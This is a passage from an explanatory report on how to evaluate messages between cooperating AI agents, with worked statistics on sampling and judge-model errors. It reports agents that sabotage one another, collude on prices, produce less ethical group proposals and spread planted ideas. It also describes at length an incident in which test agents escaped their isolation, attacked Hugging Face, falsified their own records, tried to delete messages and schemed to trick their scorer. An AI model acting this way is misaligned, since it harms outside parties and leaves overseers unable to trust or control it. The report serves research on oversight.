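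Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first days, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a bot farm.

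The evidence for the bot farm is more convincing than the estimate of human influence. Li had no posts of known origin to check the estimate against. After a shutdown, owners had to log every agent in again, and Li argues that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere the paper explains a rise in autonomous agents after the restart by saying that the autonomous agents returned first. Some agents may also have looked human-influenced because broken schedules made their timing irregular. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run before an update on 10 February, the day Li's data end.

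De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. The volume makes it unlikely that people typed most of the messages, but a simple script can also post thousands without any language model reading the replies.

What researchers filter out can change a study's conclusions. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were commands for creating or registering digital tokens. Only 28% of all posts received a comment, which made the forum look almost silent. Once Ayan removed the token commands, 61% of the remaining posts had received one.

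For some questions, it matters less whether a person or an agent wrote a post. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 1.48% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, for example because they tried to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted software. An agent that reads such a post faces the same danger whoever wrote it. Moltbook can therefore show what agents may encounter in public, but it is a poor guide to how they communicate without human involvement, or to how a shop's agents pass refund requests to one another.

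### Few public records from companies

Public studies of messages from real production systems are scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) needed complete traces of failed runs by multi-agent systems, and two public collections met this need. One has 184 failed runs on benchmark questions and the other has 19 traces from research frameworks, so neither records a company's agents serving its customers. A large incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face provides another kind of evidence, but it doesn't show what ordinary messages look like.

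*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines a system in continuous production since March 2026. It draws on 22 published incident reports from software that connects language models to OpenClaw and messaging apps. But the whole system runs on one computer for one operator, so it can't represent an organisation with many users. Studies of live systems may be scarce partly because such systems are new, since Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected their agents on purpose. Companies also have reasons to keep their records private.

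### Evaluating messages in production

A company doesn't have to wait for public data to study its own agents. The refund shop could proceed in seven steps:

1. **Record the messages.** The shop stores each message with its sender, receiver, time and cause. The cause is whatever led the agent to write it, such as a customer's request, a tool result or an earlier message. For shared files, the shop also records which agents read them.
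2. **Link them.** Each refund gets an identifier that every related message carries. By connecting each message to its cause, the shop builds a joint trace.
3. **Draw a sample.** Some messages are picked at random from all refunds, and extra ones from risky groups such as handoffs above $50.
4. **Label the sample.** A person or a judge model looks for specific faults, with the joint trace available.
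5. **Check the judge.** People label some of the same messages without seeing the judge's answers. They need to include messages that the judge accepted as well as those it flagged.
6. **Connect faults to outcomes.** The shop compares the share of wrong refunds after faulty handoffs with the share after sound ones.
7. **Act.** The shop fixes the most harmful fault, for example by adding a receipt field to the handoff, and samples again to see whether the fault has become rarer.

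Putting all the logs in one place isn't enough to link them. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 used full traces, but only one of the 20 reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph doesn't prove that one event caused another. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying it under controlled conditions or removing part of it. The shop could add "no receipt seen" to a recorded handoff, replay it in a sandbox, and check whether the payment agent still pays.

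The Moltbook study by 10a Labs shows why the fifth step matters. A language model labelled 18.28% of the posts as harmful, and experts reviewed a sample of about 400 posts from all categories. They disagreed with the model most often about posts labelled manipulative, which made up 70% of the posts labelled harmful. The 18.28% figure therefore depends mainly on the least reliable label. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious, which can remove false alarms but can't find malicious posts the model missed.

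### How many messages to check

If a share *f* of messages is faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* messages contains at least one faulty message is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of messages are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one faulty message, and would include three on average. If a careful check of 300 messages finds no faults, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

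Rarer faults need much larger samples. At a rate of 0.1%, 300 messages have only a 26% chance of including a fault, and the shop would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. The formula also holds only if the messages are independent. Five messages about the same refund often share one fault, so 300 messages from 60 refunds are less likely to include a fault than 300 from different refunds.

A purely random sample can also include too few of the messages that matter most. Suppose the agents write 10,000 messages a week and 500 of them are handoffs to the payment agent. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of those handoffs. The shop should sample the handoffs separately, then weight each group by its share of all messages when it estimates the overall fault rate.

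### Why most alarms can be false

A judge model can read all 10,000 messages, but its mistakes become a problem when faults are rare. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of faulty messages, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it accepts 95% of sound ones. With a fault rate of 1%, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
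| Faulty messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound messages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The judge wrongly flags just 5% of sound messages, but sound messages outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1.

The same effect would weaken judges that did well in research. In Cemri and colleagues' tests, 83% of the failures the judge model reported matched the experts' labels. Their figures imply that failures occurred in about 15% of the decisions and that the judge had a specificity of about 97%. If failures occurred in only 1% of decisions, roughly a fifth of the same judge's alarms would be correct. A shop therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on the shop's messages as it was in published tests.

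### Correcting the fault rate

The shop would also overestimate its fault rate if it simply counted alarms, because the judge flags 5.85% of messages when only 1% are faulty. If the judge's error rates are known, the shop can correct for them. The share of messages flagged, *a*, combines correct and false alarms:

*a* = *f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true fault rate gives

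*f* = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%.

When faults are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the shop wrongly believes the specificity is 96%, the formula gives a fault rate of 2.2%. If it believes the specificity is 94%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible. A check of 400 sound messages would measure specificity only to within about two percentage points either way, so it couldn't rule out errors of this size.

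Checking by hand gives a better estimate. At two minutes per message, a person could review all 585 alarms in about 20 hours and find the 90 real faults. They could then check 300 randomly chosen messages from the 9,415 that the judge accepted. If none of those is faulty, the fault rate among accepted messages is probably below 1%, which leaves at most about 94 missed faults. The overall rate would then be between 0.9% and about 1.8%, assuming the person labels correctly.

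Measuring sensitivity is harder, because a random sample of 300 contains only about three faulty messages to test the judge on. The shop can add messages with planted faults, as researchers do in staged tests. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the result could overstate the judge's sensitivity.

### Privacy, control groups and harm

Critics raise three serious problems with live studies: recorded messages contain private information, a live system has no obvious control group, and real customers may suffer before the evaluator learns anything. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The shop could start with a simulation, move to a sandbox and then run a monitored pilot.

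In the simulation, language models play the customers and no money moves, so the shop can run thousands of refunds, with and without receipts, and keep every message. In the sandbox, the agents use the shop's actual software with test accounts. This can reveal faults that the simulation missed, such as a case file that cuts off long notes. In the pilot, the agents handle a small share of real refunds. An employee approves each payment, and the shop limits the amounts and decides in advance what would make it end the pilot.

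The early stages reduce the privacy problem but don't remove it, because the pilot needs real messages. Private details can turn up where nobody has marked them as sensitive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the full email. The shop could record the sender, receiver, time and cause of every message but store the text of only a sample, with names and card numbers masked and a date set for deletion. But masking can hide details that an evaluator needs. If the software masks the receipt number, for instance, nobody can check whether it belonged to the right order.

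The shop can give the pilot a control group by randomly assigning half the refunds to the old handoff and half to the new form with a receipt field. Difficult cases would then be split evenly between the groups on average, so a consistent difference in wrong refunds would be due to the form. This solves the main weakness of the sixth step, where difficult refunds may cause both bad messages and bad outcomes. But detecting a small improvement takes many cases. If the form cut wrong refunds from 2% to 1%, the shop would need about 2,300 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

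Employee approval limits the harm to customers, but it can also hide errors. If the employee stops a bad payment, the final state looks correct, so the shop has to record the payment the agent was about to make. The employee could also start approving payments without reading them once most have been fine. To test whether the employee still notices errors, the shop could plant a few faulty handoffs among the real ones and block the resulting payments.

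Even a careful pilot can miss the events that make live use worth studying. A pilot with 300 handoffs has about a one-in-four chance of including a fault that affects one handoff in a thousand, and a two-week pilot can't show what an agent does with a three-month-old note. The 2025 report covers organisations that control all their own agents, but if the shop connected a courier's agent, it might never see the full trace behind that agent's messages. So the shop needs to keep sampling after the pilot, and to repeat the earlier stages when it adds an agent or connects a new service.

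## Do agents behave in groups as they do when tested alone?

If single-agent tests predicted how the shop's refund agents behave together, the shop could test the intake, policy and payment agents one at a time and read their messages only when something went wrong. Scoring messages and running group tests would matter much less. To choose a model, the shop would need the single-agent tests to predict which one does best in a group. To decide whether to launch, it would also need them to predict how well that group will do and whether it will behave acceptably.

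In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that agent systems can't be judged well by the traditional software method of testing the parts and a limited set of connections between them, because failures often arise from how models, memory, tools and other agents interact. Their review of 262 papers found that research on multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks. They counted and classified the papers without judging their quality, so the review doesn't establish how often groups behave differently from their members. Experiments that test the same models alone and together are better evidence, but nearly all of these so far are staged laboratory tests, many of them run by Anthropic on its own models.

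### A decisive fact that only one agent knows

Suppose four of the shop's agents have to choose between two couriers, North and South. All four know that North is cheaper, faster and better reviewed. Only one knows that North has lost its licence. Any agent with all the facts would choose South, but three of the four start with no reason to doubt North.

The licence is also less likely to come up, because only one agent knows about it. If each agent has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact that all four know comes up in 94% of discussions (1 − 0.5⁴), while the licence comes up in only 50%. The agent that mentions it then needs two of the other three votes for a majority. If each of the others has a 70% chance of changing its mind after hearing about the licence, at least two do so 78% of the time. The group would choose South in only about 39% of cases (0.5 × 0.78).

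In August 2026, Anthropic tested this kind of problem with groups of four agents that discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. A single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly 100% of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance, so the evidence they shared misled them.

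The models could therefore reason from the facts but often failed to pool them. Their solo scores on these tasks were all near the maximum, so they couldn't have predicted the group results. However, Anthropic also found that group performance rose with the models' general intelligence, so a harder solo test might have predicted how the models ranked in groups.

An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone why a group failed. The agent with the decisive fact may have kept it to itself, or mentioned it and then given way to the majority. The joint trace would show which happened, and the two failures need different fixes. Having every agent list what it knows before the discussion would help only with unmentioned facts. Making agents more trusting in general could backfire, because they would then do worse in Anthropic's test with a lying scout.

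### Work on shared files

Agents on a software project have to keep adjusting to one another's work, whereas a vote is a single decision. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, using five Claude models. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, where they proposed changes to the main version of the game.

Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged, and also "code sharing", which is how much of an agent's files other agents wrote. Suppose an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 20 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 20% of the first file and 80% of the second. The measure gives more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself:

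code sharing = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

A score near zero means that an agent hardly touched any file that others worked on.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups closed few. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

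All the games were bad, whichever model built them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. An evaluation of only the finished games would have failed every group without showing how differently they worked. The merge rate alone would not have shown that some groups avoided conflict by hardly working together.

Working in separate files isn't always a fault, since human programmers also divide up code to avoid conflicts. None of the games was good, so the experiment can't show whether more sharing produces better software. Its smallest groups had ten agents, so it also doesn't compare a group directly with one agent.

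### Conflicting instructions

The agents in the game experiment had a common goal. In another test, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals, after seeing a similar conflict in real use. Each copy had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

With every model, the agents soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another and protected their own changes. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

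- **force**, when one agent shut the others out;
- **passivity**, when all but one gave up;
- **truce**, when all agreed on a way to end the conflict;
- **not settled**.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. A solo test of the same job would have shown whether each agent could rewrite the program, but it would not have revealed this difference.

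The final category can also make a run look better than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions. In one of these runs, an agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contests settled the conflict, but an owner whose agent lost might have preferred to be consulted.

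### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model can also cause trouble by being too alike. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In a writing workshop, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

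Such coincidences do more harm when the agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A single-agent test can measure how often one agent makes a mistake, but not whether many agents make the same mistake together. Suppose 30 payment agents each have a 5% chance of approving a new kind of fraudulent claim. Solo tests would measure the same 5% rate whether the agents' mistakes are independent or they all react identically, and on average 1.5 agents would approve the claim in either case. But the chance that all 30 approve it is practically zero if their mistakes are independent, and 5% if they react identically. Anthropic expects agents in live use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different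 histories and won't all run on Claude.

Similar agents can also stop competing with one another. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this position normally have a reason to undercut one another until prices approach cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board even when Anthropic removed all direct channels.

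An evaluator could find the explicit agreement by reading the private messages. Without that channel, the agents communicated through their prices, and each price was accurate and clear. Matching prices don't prove collusion on their own, since competitors also match prices when they are all selling near cost. The evaluator would have to check how far prices stayed above the wholesale price.

### Agents that wait for approval only when alone

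A group of agents can also lack a safety property that each member has. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove this in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* for corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people oversee it and switch it off. The result is mathematical, and the paper does not test language models.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is really worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice. When the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, it prefers to wait if

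|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects from the action, σ² is the variance of its estimate, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits when it is unsure enough for the person's judgement to be worth having. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Alone, either agent would wait, because 0.48 is below the limit. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the combined value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the separate campaigns. The table gives the value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's value first.

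| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 acts, agent 1 does better by acting too (−0.10 against −0.18). If agent 1 waited, the person might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to do harm. Agent 1 also does slightly better by acting if agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting as well. The only stable outcome is therefore that both act without approval, although each expects a better result if both wait.

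The waiting rule explains the change. When campaign 2 is running anyway, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, which simplifies to 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.384. The variance is 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. Agent 1 no longer waits because the expected value is above that limit.

If the values of the two actions simply add up, campaign 1 adds *u*₁ whether or not campaign 2 runs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that correctable agents then always form a correctable group. This result can fail if the values depart even slightly from adding up. For example, if an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and running both brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

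The proof shows that solo tests can't guarantee that a group is correctable, but it doesn't show how often real groups fail. The main analysis covers two agents that decide simultaneously, have fixed beliefs and can't communicate. Letting agents exchange messages could help or hurt. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' cyber-defence agents in a situation with two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both act. A believable promise to wait could move those agents to the better outcome, where both wait. In the advertising example, a promise wouldn't be enough, because agent 1 would act even if it knew agent 2 was going to wait. A message would have to change what agent 1 believes about the other campaign.

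### The same job for one agent and for an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups with assigned roles, keeping the language model the same. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a situation in which a real company had faced action from US regulators. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

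In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, the recommender could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the hospital system could save money by missing cases of sepsis. Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it and had a judge model score the proposals, using criteria based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. The single agent also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between them, so role-playing alone is less likely to explain the results.

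With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, 78% of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave the groups' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. The judge model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

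The messages help to explain the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful proposals without considering the ethics. Agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy anyway. An evaluator could have found the objections in the emails but not in the final proposals, which supports the case for scoring messages.

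A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows the groups' ethics score minus the single agents' score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and groups both became more cautious with Opus 4.5, by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models, but that result is uninformative because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and groups of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Better training of individual models can therefore carry over to groups, but a developer can't tell from the solo score whether it has done so for a particular task.

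### Where single-agent scores are informative

Single-agent ability should predict group results best when the agents don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while independent agents assigned sections of code found 21.

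That comparison greatly overstates the benefit of coordination. The group used about 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were also outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within that code, Anthropic judged that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both was still useful. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could carry on unaffected, unlike a payment agent that relies on a faulty handoff.

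Larger groups can also succeed when software checks their work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof took 30 hours. A proof checker can reject a wrong step whichever agent wrote it, so the agents don't have to trust each other's work. The refund shop has no such checker for an agent's statement that it checked the policy.

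Several benchmarks have tested for a general link between solo and group scores. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, models that did well alone also tended to do well in pairs. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the gains from working in a team depended strongly on solo ability. However, teams rarely beat single agents on average, and the checking agents accepted many failed submissions.

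*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports almost no link between general capability and cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. The correlation across eight models was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. These results show that a more capable model can cooperate less well, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong positive link overall.

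The best test so far is the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). It has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and negotiations. It scores a model only on tasks the model can solve alone with full information, so a low score is more likely to reflect poor teamwork than lack of ability. General capability predicted much of the teamwork score, but models with nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. Safe behaviour could also break down in larger teams, where group pressure led to more unsafe approvals. An organisation could reasonably shortlist models by their solo scores, but it would still need a group test to choose between them.

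### How far bad behaviour spreads

If one agent behaves badly, the damage may stay small if the others don't copy it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy each other, using ideas designed to make any agent that adopts them pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others called for AI to dominate people. The researchers planted these ideas in six-agent coding teams and in chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings.

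An idea tends to keep spreading along such a chain if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that an agent passes the idea on at a meeting. Agents that had saved the idea in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on in 17%, so they would need about six.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection. The warning still worked after the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome it. Agents with a task were also less likely to spread an idea, often because the work distracted them. In a simulated forum modelled on Moltbook, the same methods failed to produce an idea that kept spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is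 real but currently limited.

These results weaken the case that one bad agent will corrupt a whole group, but they don't show that an agent's ability when tested alone predicts its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but the capable GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson also suggests that the ideas may have been easy to stop partly because researchers find it hard to simulate ideas that would spread among real agents. A warning against such ideas also wouldn't help a group that fails to share a decisive fact, because that failure can happen without any idea spreading.

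### What would settle the question

Settling the question would take an experiment that compares many models alone and in groups on the same tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) is a good starting point. It first tests one agent with all the information and a chance to revise its answer, because agents in a conversation also get several passes at a problem. It then tests two copies of the same model, each with part of the information, and finally two different models in the same setup. The drop in performance from one agent to two copies measures how much is lost by having to communicate, and the mixed pairs show whether that loss depends on the partner.

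Researchers would need to extend this design to larger groups and keep the total number of tokens equal. They would also need to score both conduct and success, since Shen and colleagues' groups did better at the task but behaved worse. Most of the experiments above used copies of one model, so testing mixed groups is especially important. The researchers would need about 29 models, compared with the eight in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 between solo and group scores.

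A correlation between solo and group scores would still not be enough to decide whether to launch. The researchers should use solo scores to predict group results on new tasks, publish the predictions in advance, and compare them with the actual results, including those from live use. If the predictions were usually within a few points for both success and conduct, companies could safely spend less on evaluating messages. If models with equal solo scores kept producing very different group results, companies would have to test the groups themselves.

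The shop can run a small version of this comparison now by giving 300 test refunds to one agent with all the rules, records and tools, and the same 300 to its three agents. If the single agent asks for missing receipts and the group doesn't, the failure comes from dividing the work, and the shop should check the handoffs.

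## Can investigators find and understand the messages?

The refund shop can check its handoffs because it has only three agents, knows which channel they use and can store everything they write. Anyone who scores messages needs a record like that. If part of it is missing or only the agents can understand it, the scores cover only the messages the evaluator found and understood. The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from an incident during OpenAI's internal testing in July 2026.

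OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 made contact through shared infrastructure and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states that neither model had the safeguards it uses in its products, so this test can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

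### From storage entries to messages

OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. The researchers took no payment but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

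The agents' main message board was a storage area that held about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these first. About 1.2 million entries began this way. Wijk and colleagues checked the remaining 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

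Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents shared files by cutting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces and storing each piece as a separate entry. After the researchers put the pieces back together, about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files remained. Counting entries would have overestimated the amount of communication by a factor of about 17.

The researchers then sorted the entries with text patterns, which mostly looked for the label at the start of a message.

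| Category | Typical labels | Entries, 7–13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | ANSWER, INFO, IDEA | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | ASK, HELP, REVIEW | 19,261 |
| Results | RESULT, REPORT, SUCCESS | 6,716 |
| Coordination | HOLD, ASSIGN, VETO | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | Various | 3,115 |
| Pieces of files | FILE and numbered parts | 972,978 (5,161 files) |
| Uncategorised | None recognised | 75,169 |

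The five kinds of message add up to about 70,000 entries, more than the 63,000 messages in the researchers' summary, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The patterns also rely on the label an agent chose, which may not match what the message does. One agent pressed another to volunteer for a risky test in a message that began with ANSWER, so the patterns would count it as information. Wijk and colleagues expect most of the 351 entries in one smaller category, for a type of automatic alert, to be false matches.

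### Linking messages to writers and readers

A message on the board doesn't show who read it or what the reader did next. To find out, the researchers used about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' raw reasoning and often ran to millions of tokens. AI agents searched the traces for the action that wrote a message and the actions that read it. The researchers had to assemble a partial joint trace afterwards because the system wasn't designed to keep one.

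The researchers also had to reconstruct the order of events, since the traces gave no times for individual actions. They started from moments when an agent happened to see the time and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, and where they were sparse, an estimate could be hours off. Such errors matter when an evaluator is trying to tell whether an agent copied an idea or had it first.

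The researchers also measured how much messages influenced their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages in each stretch of a trace and rated each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it did. The researchers squared these ratings, so one reading rated 5 counts slightly more than six rated 2. A plain count of messages would have understated how much of the agents' work was devoted to the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack, compared with about 90% of the messages rated very important.

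The whole analysis used about $400,000 of computing, or nearly $6 for each message or file. At that price, the shop would pay about $29 to examine the five messages behind an $80 refund. The shop's agents leave much shorter traces, so the real cost would be far lower, but it could hardly afford to investigate every refund this way.

### How complete was the record?

To test whether they had the right traces, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages, only the agent responsible for six, and neither for the last one. The researchers conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the traces contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

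With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around the 93 runs from about 86% to 97%. Small gaps also add up over a chain of messages. If an evaluator has a 93% chance of tracing each message, and the gaps are independent, the evaluator will be able to trace all five messages in a chain only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵).

An earlier version of this test led OpenAI to supply a larger set of traces. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the attack. In these, the researchers could find the writers of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of 6 of the 15, so a failed search doesn't prove that a trace is missing. A larger sample then suggested that the first set held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI responded with a new set of about 1,200 traces, chosen by a simple search for agents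 that had used the board. Without the test, the investigators might have drawn their conclusions from a selected minority of the relevant activity.

The test starts from messages on the main board, so it can't detect messages sent through other channels. Agents also communicated through other parts of the same system and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within that system, and the researchers' scans suggested that the other channels carried a small minority. But most of the traces were collected because they mentioned the main board. Both the test and the scans would probably have missed an agent that used only another channel.

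Some of the records were also missing or false. Occasional restarts of the agents' environments erased records of an estimated 3% to 4% of their activity. Agents had falsified some records of their own actions in at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, though they acknowledge that more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. Agents also tried to delete messages. The researchers saw no attempt succeed, but they couldn't rule it out because some agents had gained extensive control of the system before OpenAI copied the board. The shop can reduce this risk by sending a copy of each message to storage that its agents cannot change.

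### What the linked messages revealed

The board began when one agent asked for ideas about its own task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on, most messages were about valid solutions to individual tasks, but by 10 July most were about shared projects to trick the program that the agents expected to score them.

The linked messages show how a request could grow into such a project. On 9 July, an agent asked whether others had seen their working environments suddenly restart. The agents hoped that restarts might help them cheat, so they began to look for the cause. They blamed a shortage of memory until several agents reported restarts without one. Another agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of restarts would come. A coordinator then put one agent in charge of the question, with little success. Eventually, a different agent built a system that automatically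 reported restarts to the board. Any one agent's traces would contain only part of this history.

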